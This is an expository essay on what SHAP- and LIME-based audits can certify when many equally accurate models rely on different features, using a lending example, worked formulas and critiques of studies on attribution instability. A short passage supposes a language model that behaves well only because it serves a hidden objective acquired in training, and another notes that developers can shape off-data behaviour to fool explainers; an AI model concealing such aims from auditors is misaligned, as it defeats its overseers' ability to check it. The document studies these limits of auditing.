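# What feature-attribution audits can certify when many models are equally accurate

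## What an attribution-based audit measures and claims

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. For a model that predicts loan defaults, missed payments might get a large score and the applicant's postcode a score near zero. A method that computes these scores is called an explainer. The best-known explainers, SHAP and LIME, work on any model because they only need to send it inputs and record its outputs. An attribution-based audit treats the scores as evidence of why a model makes its decisions, which accuracy figures do not show.

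What an attribution-based audit can certify is limited because equally accurate models can rely on different features, and because a developer can build a model for which the explainer identifies the wrong features. Both limits depend on how explainers calculate their scores, so this section explains that calculation first.

### A lender with two explanations to give

A lender might score loan applications with a model it trained on past loans. Its supervisor wants to know that the model does not use a sensitive feature, such as race or sex, and rejected applicants want reasons. One set of attributions seems able to serve both purposes. The lender could show the supervisor that the attributions for sex are near zero across all applications, and it could list in each rejection letter the features that counted most against the applicant.

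In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the letter. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that the notice must state specific reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Failing to reach the lender's qualifying score does not count as a reason. A circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2022), confirmed that the duty also binds lenders who rely on complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the duty remains, and the agency's official interpretation still covers the statement of specific reasons. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes made by amendments in force since 21 July 2026, none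 of which concerns these notices. One ended liability under the Act for disparate impact, meaning a neutral practice that falls harder on a protected group. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain adverse decisions that rest on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit assessment. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The article's start date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. It is unsettled how far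 an applicant can enforce the right before then. A private lender's model already in service by that date comes under the high-risk regime only if its design later changes significantly. For consumer credit, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) separately provides for an explanation of automated creditworthiness assessments, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026.

None of these texts prescribes an explainer. The lender picks one, and the choice affects the answer.

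### LIME: a straight line fitted near one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is based on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly near a single input. Linear models are easy to read, so LIME fits one near that input and reports its weights.

To explain the decision on an input $x$, LIME first describes $x$ as a string of ones, $x'$, with a one for each component that a person could understand (a word in a text, say, or a patch of an image). It keeps a random selection of the ones and sets the others to zero, which gives a perturbed copy $z'$. It translates the copy back into a full input $z$ and runs the model $f$ on it. After many repeats LIME has a small data set of perturbed inputs and model outputs. It then looks for the simple model $g$ that fits this data best, with more weight on copies close to $x$:

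$$\min_g\ \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ measures distance, $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalizes long explanations. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues tested, $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ features. The weights of $g$ are the attributions.

The analyst chooses $D$, $\sigma$ and $K$, and different choices can give different scores for the same decision. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that where a model is highly non-linear even near $x$, no faithful linear explanation may exist. They suggest measuring how well $g$ fits. This helps, but the check uses the same perturbed inputs as the fit, so a good result shows only that $g$ matches $f$ on those inputs, which may look nothing like real loan applications.

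Explainers produce many off-data inputs, which are artificial inputs that don't resemble what the model receives in use. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed this for tabular data. They perturbed the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida in the style of LIME, adding random noise to each feature separately. When they plotted the real and perturbed records together in two dimensions, the two groups had clearly different distributions.

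### SHAP: dividing the output among the features

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Suppose the features become known one at a time, in random order. Each one moves the expected output up or down as it arrives, and its score is the average of that movement over all possible orders. With $M$ features in the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

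$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to $f(x)-v(\varnothing)$, the gap between this applicant's score and the expected score when nothing is known about the applicant.

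Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness result that is a major reason for SHAP's standing. Among explanations that add up one score per feature, only the Shapley formula satisfies three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same when the model changes. The theorem takes $v$ as given, but a model usually has no output for an application with half its fields missing. Somebody has to decide what a missing feature means, and there are two main answers.

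Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features with values from a reference distribution, usually drawn from the data, and ignores any connection between them and the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are plausible given the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

When salary is known and tax paid is missing, marginal SHAP can pair a salary of 200,000 with a student's tax bill. Conditional SHAP avoids such pairings, but it requires the analyst to estimate how every group of features depends on every other, which is hard. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation manageable. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that Lundberg and Lee's 2017 method therefore computes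 the marginal version in practice.

A feature's score also depends on the reference distribution. For a linear model with weight $\beta_i$ on feature $i$, marginal SHAP reduces to $\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the reference data. Suppose the model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for every thousand of income, and the applicant earns 40,000. If the average applicant earns 45,000, income gets a score of −0.1. If the lender uses only approved applicants as the reference, and they average 60,000, income gets −0.4. Income could top the list of reasons in one letter and be missing from the other, even though the model and the applicant are the same. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) uses a formula of this kind to unify several Shapley-based explainers, which differ in their reference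 distributions.

Computing the scores exactly means evaluating $v$ on every subset of features, which for twenty features is over a million subsets. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, can sample subsets instead. It solves the same kind of regression as LIME, with no penalty $\Omega$, and with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

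With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125, so the regression gives more weight to inputs in which nearly all features are known or nearly all are missing. The empty and full subsets get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up exactly. LIME's own weights don't guarantee this. Both methods are perturbation explainers, which change parts of an input and measure how the output changes.

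Gradient methods score a feature by the slope of the output as that feature alone changes. Integrated Gradients, a well-known example, adds up these slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input under study. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all cases and measures how much accuracy falls, which gives a score for the model as a whole and not for one decision.

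These methods can disagree a good deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want studies to report those assumptions along with the scores. A line in the lender's audit file that reads "SHAP value for sex: 0.00" cannot be interpreted unless the file also states which version of SHAP and which reference data were used.

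### Two features that are always equal

A small example shows how much an attribution depends on the definition of a missing feature. Suppose a data set has two features that are equal in every record and average zero. Model $f$ returns the first feature, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and model $g$ returns the second, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$, for which both models return 1.

Two features can arrive in only two orders, so the score of feature 1 is the average of $v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})$. The table gives the values used in this calculation.

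| Known features | Marginal, $f$ | Marginal, $g$ | Conditional, $f$ | Conditional, $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Scores (feature 1, feature 2)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 1)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** | **(0.5, 0.5)** |

For each model, marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the feature in that model's formula. Conditional SHAP gives both models the same scores, because the value of either feature determines the value of the other, and therefore the output.

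The models agree on every record that the data could contain, so an explainer has to run them on other inputs to tell them apart. If the features take the values 1 and −1 equally often, marginal SHAP will at some point combine the known second feature, 1, with a first feature of −1. On the input $(-1,1)$, $f$ returns −1 and $g$ returns 1. No applicant will ever submit that input, yet the whole difference between the attributions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ comes from inputs of this kind. LIME, gradients and permutation importance would also use off-data inputs to separate $f$ from $g$. LIME perturbs the two features separately, a gradient measures the effect of changing one while the other is held fixed, and permutation importance breaks the link between them by shuffling.

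Exact equality is the extreme case of collinearity, where features are so strongly correlated that either can stand in for the other. The effect fades gradually as the correlation weakens. If the two features are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the best guess for feature 1 when feature 2 equals 1 is $\rho$. Conditional SHAP then gives model $f$ the scores $(1-\rho/2,\ \rho/2)$. At a correlation of 0.8, the feature that $f$ never reads still gets 0.4 out of 1.

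Now suppose feature 2 is the sensitive one. Model $g$ uses it and model $f$ doesn't, yet both approve and reject exactly the same people, so comparing approval rates between groups cannot distinguish them. A rule against intentionally using the sensitive feature might, and federal credit enforcement in the United States has now moved roughly to that kind of rule. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe a similar pair of credit models. The two made the same prediction on every data point, but the explanation for one rested on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments.

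*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a nearly identical example, with a second feature that only partly tracks the first, and concludes that conditional SHAP scores can mislead because they credit a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues think the lender's choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data."

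Their evidence for the marginal version comes from lending. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking. But for a linear model, a feature's marginal score is by definition the change that comes from setting it to its average, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The test also changes each feature without changing the features correlated with it, which real applicants can seldom do.

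Chen and colleagues' case for conditional SHAP is more relevant to the lender's supervisor. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP therefore assigned body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP assigned it a clearly nonzero score because it correlates with features the model does use. Likewise, if a lender deletes the sensitive feature, its marginal score will be zero however much the remaining features reveal about race or sex. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional scores could expose this indirect dependence, though they grant that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find the stand-in features.

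So a zero from marginal SHAP and a positive score from conditional SHAP can both be correct for the same model, because they measure different things. The supervisor may well have wanted only one of them.

### Four claims an audit may have to support

People who commission audits want conclusions about models, and the conclusions vary a lot in strength. Four of them come up again and again:

1. This model used this feature in this decision.
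2. This model does not rely on this feature in use.
3. No model from this training procedure would rely on it.
4. The model has no hidden aim.

A rejection letter needs claim 1, which is also the claim that explainers come closest to addressing. Although it concerns one fixed model and one input, it still depends on how "used" is defined. On the marginal definition, $g$ used feature 2 and $f$ did not, but on the conditional definition the two models cannot differ, since they never differ on real data. An auditor who chooses the marginal definition can get a definite answer, but must trust the model's behaviour on off-data inputs. Accuracy on real cases does not constrain that behaviour, so a dishonest developer can shape it.

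The supervisor's question is claim 2, which is much harder because it denies claim 1 for every decision the model will make. An audit computes scores for only a sample of decisions, so it may miss a model that uses the sensitive feature only for some rare type of applicant. The words "in use" also limit the claim to inputs the model will actually receive, and on those inputs $f$ and $g$ give the same outputs. Whether $f$ relies on feature 2 therefore depends on the meaning of "relying". If it means that the decisions would change without the information the feature carries, $f$ relies on feature 2 as much as $g$ does, but if it means that the feature appears in the formula, only $g$ does. The lender and its supervisor should agree on the meaning before running an explainer, and Chen and colleagues' survey example suggests that they would often want to check both.

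Claim 3 is about the training procedure that produced the model, which includes the data, the type of model, the settings and the choice of random seeds. The lender needs a claim like this if it retrains every few months and does not want a new audit each time. In the example, $f$ and $g$ are equally accurate on the data, so a procedure that selects for accuracy does not favor either. A clean result for $f$ is therefore no evidence that the next run won't return $g$. To support Claim 3, an auditor would have to reason about all the models in the class that are about as good as the best one (the Rashomon set), or at least those the procedure can reach.

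Claim 4 matters for AI systems that could give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons, such as a language model that behaves well because good behaviour serves some other objective it acquired in training. It isn't relevant to the lender's model, since nobody suspects a default predictor of having aims. An explainer can score the words of a language model's prompt by how much they changed the answer. An aim is not an input feature, so it gets no score, and any evidence attributions provide about it is indirect.

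## Why equally accurate models can rely on different features

In the example of two features that are always equal, no real record could reveal that one model used the first feature and the other used the second. Features in real data rarely match exactly, but a lender that trains several models on the same loans can still end up with some that predict defaults about equally well from different information. The causes are correlated features, limited or noisy data, flexible types of model and randomness in training.

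### The Rashomon set

Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of one crime. His simplest example was a regression limited to five of 30 available variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. He showed three such equations with errors within 1% of each other. Each used a different set of variables and so gave a different picture of what drives the outcome. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) points out that Breiman did not claim to be the first to notice this.

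Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives the formal definition. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ measured on the data and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\}$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves. The analyst chooses the class, the loss and the tolerance, so one data set can have many Rashomon sets. Brunet and colleagues treat two models as approximately equivalent if nobody could justify using one instead of the other, which is a sensible guide to setting $\varepsilon$. A lender that would never reject a model over a 1% difference in loss should count everything within 1%.

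A large Rashomon set complicates an audit only if its models differ substantially. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that they often do, and that good models can differ dramatically in which variables matter to them. Parikh cites a credit-scoring data set from the company FICO, on which boosted trees depended heavily on an external risk score, while logistic regression depended on the share of revolving credit in use. Shuffling those features raised the two models' losses by 18% and 23%, respectively. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because accuracy varied between models. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On this data it ranged from 0.757 for a random forest to 0.801 for logistic regression, a difference that many lenders would consider meaningful.

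### How correlation lets weight move between features

A linear model with two features shows exactly how much room correlation creates. Suppose the model is $f(x)=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. At the best coefficients, the prediction errors are uncorrelated with both features. If somebody then changes the coefficients by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the extra squared error is just the average of $(\delta_1x_1+\delta_2x_2)^2$:

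$$L=L^*+\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2+2r\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

Now move weight $d/\sqrt2$ from one coefficient to the other, so that $\delta_1=d/\sqrt2$ and $\delta_2=-d/\sqrt2$. The squared error rises by

$$\frac{d^2}{2}+\frac{d^2}{2}-r\,d^2=d^2(1-r)$$

Adding $d/\sqrt2$ to both coefficients instead would increase the loss by $d^2(1+r)$. The Rashomon set is therefore an ellipse, and for positive $r$ its long axis runs in the direction that raises one coefficient and lowers the other by the same amount. At $r=0.99$ the ellipse is about 14 times as long as it is wide.

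Suppose the best coefficients are (0.5, 0.5), the minimum loss is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01. Then $d$ can be at most $0.1/\sqrt{1-r}$, and each coefficient can move by about $0.071/\sqrt{1-r}$ in this direction. The table gives the resulting ranges and the largest gap the trade can create between the two features' SHAP scores for an applicant with both features equal to 1.

| Correlation $r$ | Range of each coefficient | Largest gap, marginal SHAP | Largest gap, conditional SHAP |
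|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | −0.21 to 1.21 | 1.41 | 0.01 |

All of these models have a loss within 1% of the best. At a correlation of 0.95, one of them puts more than four times as much weight on the first feature as on the second, and another does the reverse.

Collinearity makes equally accurate models look more different in the marginal SHAP column and more similar in the conditional one, because the two methods define a missing feature differently. For this applicant, the marginal scores differ by $\beta_1-\beta_2$, which can grow as the features become more alike. If the features are jointly normal, the conditional scores differ by only $(1-r)(\beta_1-\beta_2)$, because each feature also gets credit for the information it carries about the other.

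At 0.99 a coefficient can change sign. Brunet and colleagues worked out when this can happen in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\alpha$ on the squared coefficients. In their setting the Shapley value of feature $k$ is $\theta_kx_k$, where $\theta_k$ is its coefficient, so for a given applicant the value reverses sign only if the coefficient does. Within the Rashomon set, $\theta_k$ can take any value in an interval around the best one, and the sign can reverse if that interval includes zero. For a feature that is independent of the others, the interval extends on each side by

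$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{s_k^2+\alpha}}$$

where $s_k^2$ is the average square of the feature. With a variance of 1, no penalty and a tolerance of 0.01, this is 0.1. A feature whose best coefficient is 0.05 can therefore change sign without any correlation at all.

Brunet and colleagues show that the interval widens as two features become more strongly correlated. In the two-feature example without a penalty, it extends by $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-r^2)}$ on each side, so a best coefficient of 0.5 can turn negative once $r$ passes about 0.98. The lender could then have two equally good models, one that counts a high value of the feature in an applicant's favour and one that counts it against them.

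It takes much less to reverse a ranking. The two coefficients can swap order if the gap between their best values is smaller than $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/(1-r)}$. The closer the features are in importance, the less correlation this requires. With best values of 0.6 and 0.4, $r$ must exceed 0.5, while with 0.8 and 0.2, it must exceed 0.94.

### Limited data, flexible models and random seeds

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural ones. The distinction is useful for judging whether more data would help.

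The statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes. In the linear example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the lender has 1,000 loans. The estimated difference between the two coefficients then has a standard error of about 0.04 at $r=0$ and 0.45 at $r=0.99$. Two lenders with separate samples from the same population could easily fit models that rank the features differently, even if nothing in their training was random. At $r=0.99$, a lender would need 100,000 loans to bring the standard error back to 0.04.

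Parikh says this kind of multiplicity fades as the sample grows, which is true if the analyst also tightens the tolerance, since more data lets the analyst detect smaller differences in loss. Cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the range at $r=0.99$ to between 0.43 and 0.57. But a lender that keeps accepting any model within 1% of the best will keep the same ellipse however many loans it collects.

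According to Parikh, Semenova and colleagues showed in 2023 that noise also has an indirect effect. Noisy outcomes make models perform worse on new data than in training, analysts respond by choosing simpler classes of model, and a larger share of the models in those classes tends to be near the best. But a larger share of a smaller class is not necessarily a more varied set, so this is weaker evidence about attributions than about the number of good models.

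In flexible model classes such as neural networks, the main structural cause is that the loss can have many separate minima of similar depth, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Some differences between these minima do not affect an audit. Rearranging the neurons in a layer, for example, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, so SHAP and LIME would score both versions alike. Audit results can differ when functions nearly agree on the data but behave differently around it, because explainers' scores depend on that surrounding behavior.

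Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small neural networks on artificial data with two features, changing only the random seed. The best 3% had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some inputs, these networks made nearly the same prediction, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. If such networks were used to assess applicants, an applicant at such an input would get the same decision from each network, but a gradient method could give quite different reasons depending on the network.

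Parikh also describes image classifiers that Feng and colleagues trained to be accurate while using different concepts. One recognized a tiger from "orange" and "stripes," another from "stalker" and "hunter," and another from "jungle" and "bush." The experiment shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them, because this training rewarded diversity. Parikh notes that changing only the random seed often produces different weights with similar reasoning.

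Random seeds and other training choices are procedural causes. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order in which the network sees the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source while holding the other two fixed, on three tabular and two image data sets. They then compared attributions only between networks that predicted the same class for the same input, so differences in attributions did not simply reflect different predicted classes.

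Changing the starting weights often produced a wider spread of accuracy, so fewer networks were close enough to the best to be in the Rashomon set. The networks in the set often disagreed more in their predictions and, on the tabular data, generally had the least overlap in their highest-scoring features. Changing the data order or dropout tended to give larger Rashomon sets whose members made more consistent predictions. An auditor therefore cannot use the number of good models to judge how much their explanations might vary.

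### One ranking for all the models

Companies often summarize an audit as a list of features ranked by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no single list can describe every good model when the models conflict.

Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP value. Write $j\succ k$ when a ranking places $j$ above $k$. No ranking can place each of two features above the other. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties:

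- **Faithful:** if $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$, then $j\succ k$, for every model $f$.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for all models.
- **Complete:** for every two features, either $j\succ k$ or $k\succ j$.

No ranking has all three properties if, for every pair of features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another model scores the second higher.

One such pair of features is enough for the proof. Suppose a ranking has all three properties, and let $f$ and $f'$ be models that score features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. Since the ranking is complete, it puts one of the features first, say $j$. Since it is stable, it puts $j$ first for both models. But one of the models, say $f'$, scores $k$ higher, so to be faithful to $f'$ the ranking must put $k$ first. It cannot do both, so no ranking has all three properties.

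Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The result is certain, but it follows almost directly from its assumption. If two models rank two features in opposite orders, no single order can match both. In an appendix, Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that requiring one fixed ranking makes the problem "trivially impossible." The definitions don't include accuracy, so the theorem would hold even if one of the conflicting models were useless. The theorem therefore doesn't address how often *accurate* models conflict, which is what matters for audits.

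Caraker and colleagues give a separate argument, based on symmetry, that equally accurate models can rank features in opposite orders. They consider two features that can be swapped without changing the joint distribution of features and outcomes. If an accurate model gives the first feature a higher attribution score, swapping the two inputs before applying the model produces a second model. The second model has the same expected loss, because the swap doesn't change the data distribution, but its attributions for the two features are reversed. So if the model class includes these swapped versions, every accurate model that scores the two features unequally has an equally accurate counterpart with the opposite ranking.

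The argument is sound and applies to many model classes, including neural networks and boosted trees. But it requires the features to be equally informative about the outcome, a demanding condition that correlation alone does not ensure. Correlation is not strictly necessary either. At $r=0$, the linear example already contains models with coefficients (0.57, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.57). Correlation allows the two models in such a pair to differ much more.

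Caraker and colleagues go further and state that whenever features are correlated, a training algorithm that treats them alike will rank each one first half the time. Their proof again needs the data to be symmetric, but they leave this condition out of the statement. It matters in their own test on LendingClub loans, where age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions and always ranked first. The proof also depends on exact ties having zero probability, which they argue only informally.

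They also conclude that conditional SHAP does not remove the conflict when the two features have equal effects and occupy equivalent positions in the causal structure. This is correct for the order of the scores but does not cover their size. In the linear example, the gap between conditional scores almost vanishes at high correlation. Their experiments don't settle the question either, because they used a mode of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, does not compute conditional scores exactly.

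### Boosted trees, the lasso and random forests

The training method affects how far apart the scores of two correlated features end up. Boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by earlier ones. If the first tree splits on income, it removes much of the signal that income shares with a correlated feature, so later trees gain less from splitting on that feature. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) names this effect and presents evidence that it concentrates SHAP scores on an arbitrary member of a correlated group.

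In Caraker and colleagues' model of the effect, the first split leaves only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's variance unexplained, where $\rho$ is the correlation within the group. They derive that the feature chosen first will be used $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as each of the others, which is 5.3 times as often at a correlation of 0.9. When they trained models with XGBoost, a popular boosting program, the measured ratio was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The formula correctly predicts that the first feature is used more often, but it greatly overstates the effect for real trees. They describe it as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

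The lasso is a linear regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. Parikh notes that it tends to select one feature arbitrarily from a correlated group. The two-feature geometry shows why. Moving weight from one positive coefficient to another leaves the lasso penalty unchanged, so only a small increase in loss, $d^2(1-r)$, keeps the weight evenly split. A little sampling noise can push all of it onto one feature. Ridge regression adds a penalty of $\alpha d^2$ for the same move, so it tends to keep the weight shared.

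Caraker and colleagues claim too much when they say the lasso keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group, which would make the ratio of importance infinite at any positive correlation. With unlimited data and best coefficients of (0.5, 0.5), a lasso with a mild penalty would give both features the same positive weight at every correlation below 1, because the squared error is lowest when the weight is split evenly.

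In a random forest, each tree trains independently on a random sample of the data. One tree may rely on income and the next on a feature that resembles it, but neither choice affects the other trees. The differences average out over $T$ trees, and Caraker and colleagues estimate that the ratio approaches 1 with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. They did not formalize this part in Lean or test it by experiment. Even if it holds, the order of two nearly equal scores can still flip from one forest to the next. Under the theorem, such a flip counts the same as one between 0.82 and 0.18, even though the scores barely change.

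### Is a single-model fairness audit a coin flip?

Caraker and colleagues apply their result to audits for discrimination. Suppose a model uses postcode, which can stand in for race, and a correlated feature that raises no such concern. An auditor flags the model if postcode has the higher SHAP score. Caraker and colleagues claim that if the two features have similar importance, the auditor will flag the model about half the time, and two independent audits will disagree half the time.

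This follows from the symmetry argument when two features are exactly equally important, but it conflicts with another formula in the paper when they are only similar in importance. If the average gap between their scores is $\mu$, and its standard deviation across training runs is $\sigma$, the less important feature scores higher with probability of about $\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation counts as similar under the theorem's condition, but the formula then gives the less important feature only a 16% chance of scoring higher. Two audits would disagree on the ranking about 27% of the time, which is well below the 50% expected from a coin flip but still a serious problem for an auditor.

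Caraker and colleagues ran simulations to find how far apart two features' true effects must be before their ranking stops flipping, but the results are too inconsistent for auditors to rely on. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true effects, the ranking flips 48% of the time in one table and never in a finer set of runs. They conclude from the first table that one effect must be nearly twice the other for a stable ranking at this correlation, but in the finer runs effects of 1.1 and 0.9 are enough.

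The probability of one half also applies to repeated training, not to repeated audits of one model. A new seed produces a new model, which may actually rely more on postcode than the old one did. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless write that the audit's conclusion depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute. In the linear example, the model with weights of 0.82 and 0.18 does use the first feature more, as marginal SHAP correctly reports. Two auditors who examine that model with the same explainer and reference data will agree, apart from any sampling error in the explainer. Caraker and colleagues accept elsewhere that their theorem concerns the Rashomon set and that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Even retraining may not change the ranking. When they turned off all random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, 50 different seeds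 gave identical rankings.

The lender's supervisor can therefore use SHAP to rank the deployed model's features by importance, within the limits of the chosen definition, but cannot assume that the ranking will be the same for next quarter's model.

The supervisor may also not need a ranking, because the original question was whether the model uses the sensitive feature at all. That answer can be the same across equally accurate models even when the ranking differs. In the linear example, at a correlation of 0.95, either feature can rank first, but every model in the Rashomon set gives the sensitive feature a weight of at least 0.18. At 0.99, the set also includes models that give it no weight.

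## How much explanations change when a model is retrained

Two good models can rank correlated features in opposite orders, but the theory doesn't show how often retraining changes an explanation in practice. For the lender, that frequency determines how many rejected applicants would have received different reasons if it had trained its model with another random seed. Researchers measure three quantities: how many good models there are, how often their predictions differ, and how often their attributions differ. The first two are easier to measure but are poor guides to the third.

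### Conflicting predictions

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how much equally accurate models disagree in their predictions. Both compare a baseline model $f_0$, the one the lender would normally deploy, with every other model in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one of these models would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the lender replaced the baseline with one other model:

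$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)],\qquad \text{discrepancy}=\max_{f\in\mathcal R(\varepsilon)}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. Ambiguity allows a different model to change each person's prediction, while discrepancy requires a single model to make all the changes, so discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity.

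Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. Each of the four combinations of features has 25 people, and the outcome is positive when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four groups right, and there are four ways to do so, each misclassifying a different group. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. But every person's prediction depends on the choice of classifier, so the ambiguity is 100%.

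The example also shows why less accurate models can disagree more. Two models disagree about a yes-or-no prediction only when exactly one of them is wrong, so their discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Here that sum is 50%, and the classifiers' discrepancy is also 50%.

The paper's best-known result comes from COMPAS data on 5,380 criminal defendants in Florida. The most accurate linear classifier predicted rearrest with an error rate of 32.7%. Among all linear classifiers within one percentage point of that error rate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight recidivism data sets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. In predictions of rearrest for a violent crime, ambiguity also differed by race, at 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

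These figures come from a deliberate search. For each defendant, Marx and colleagues used integer programming to look for the most accurate linear classifier that would reverse that defendant's prediction. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, as an ordinary analyst might, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%. The lender should expect figures closer to these if it only adjusts its settings. The figures from the search matter more if somebody could choose the model strategically, or if an applicant wants to know whether any equally good model would have approved the loan.

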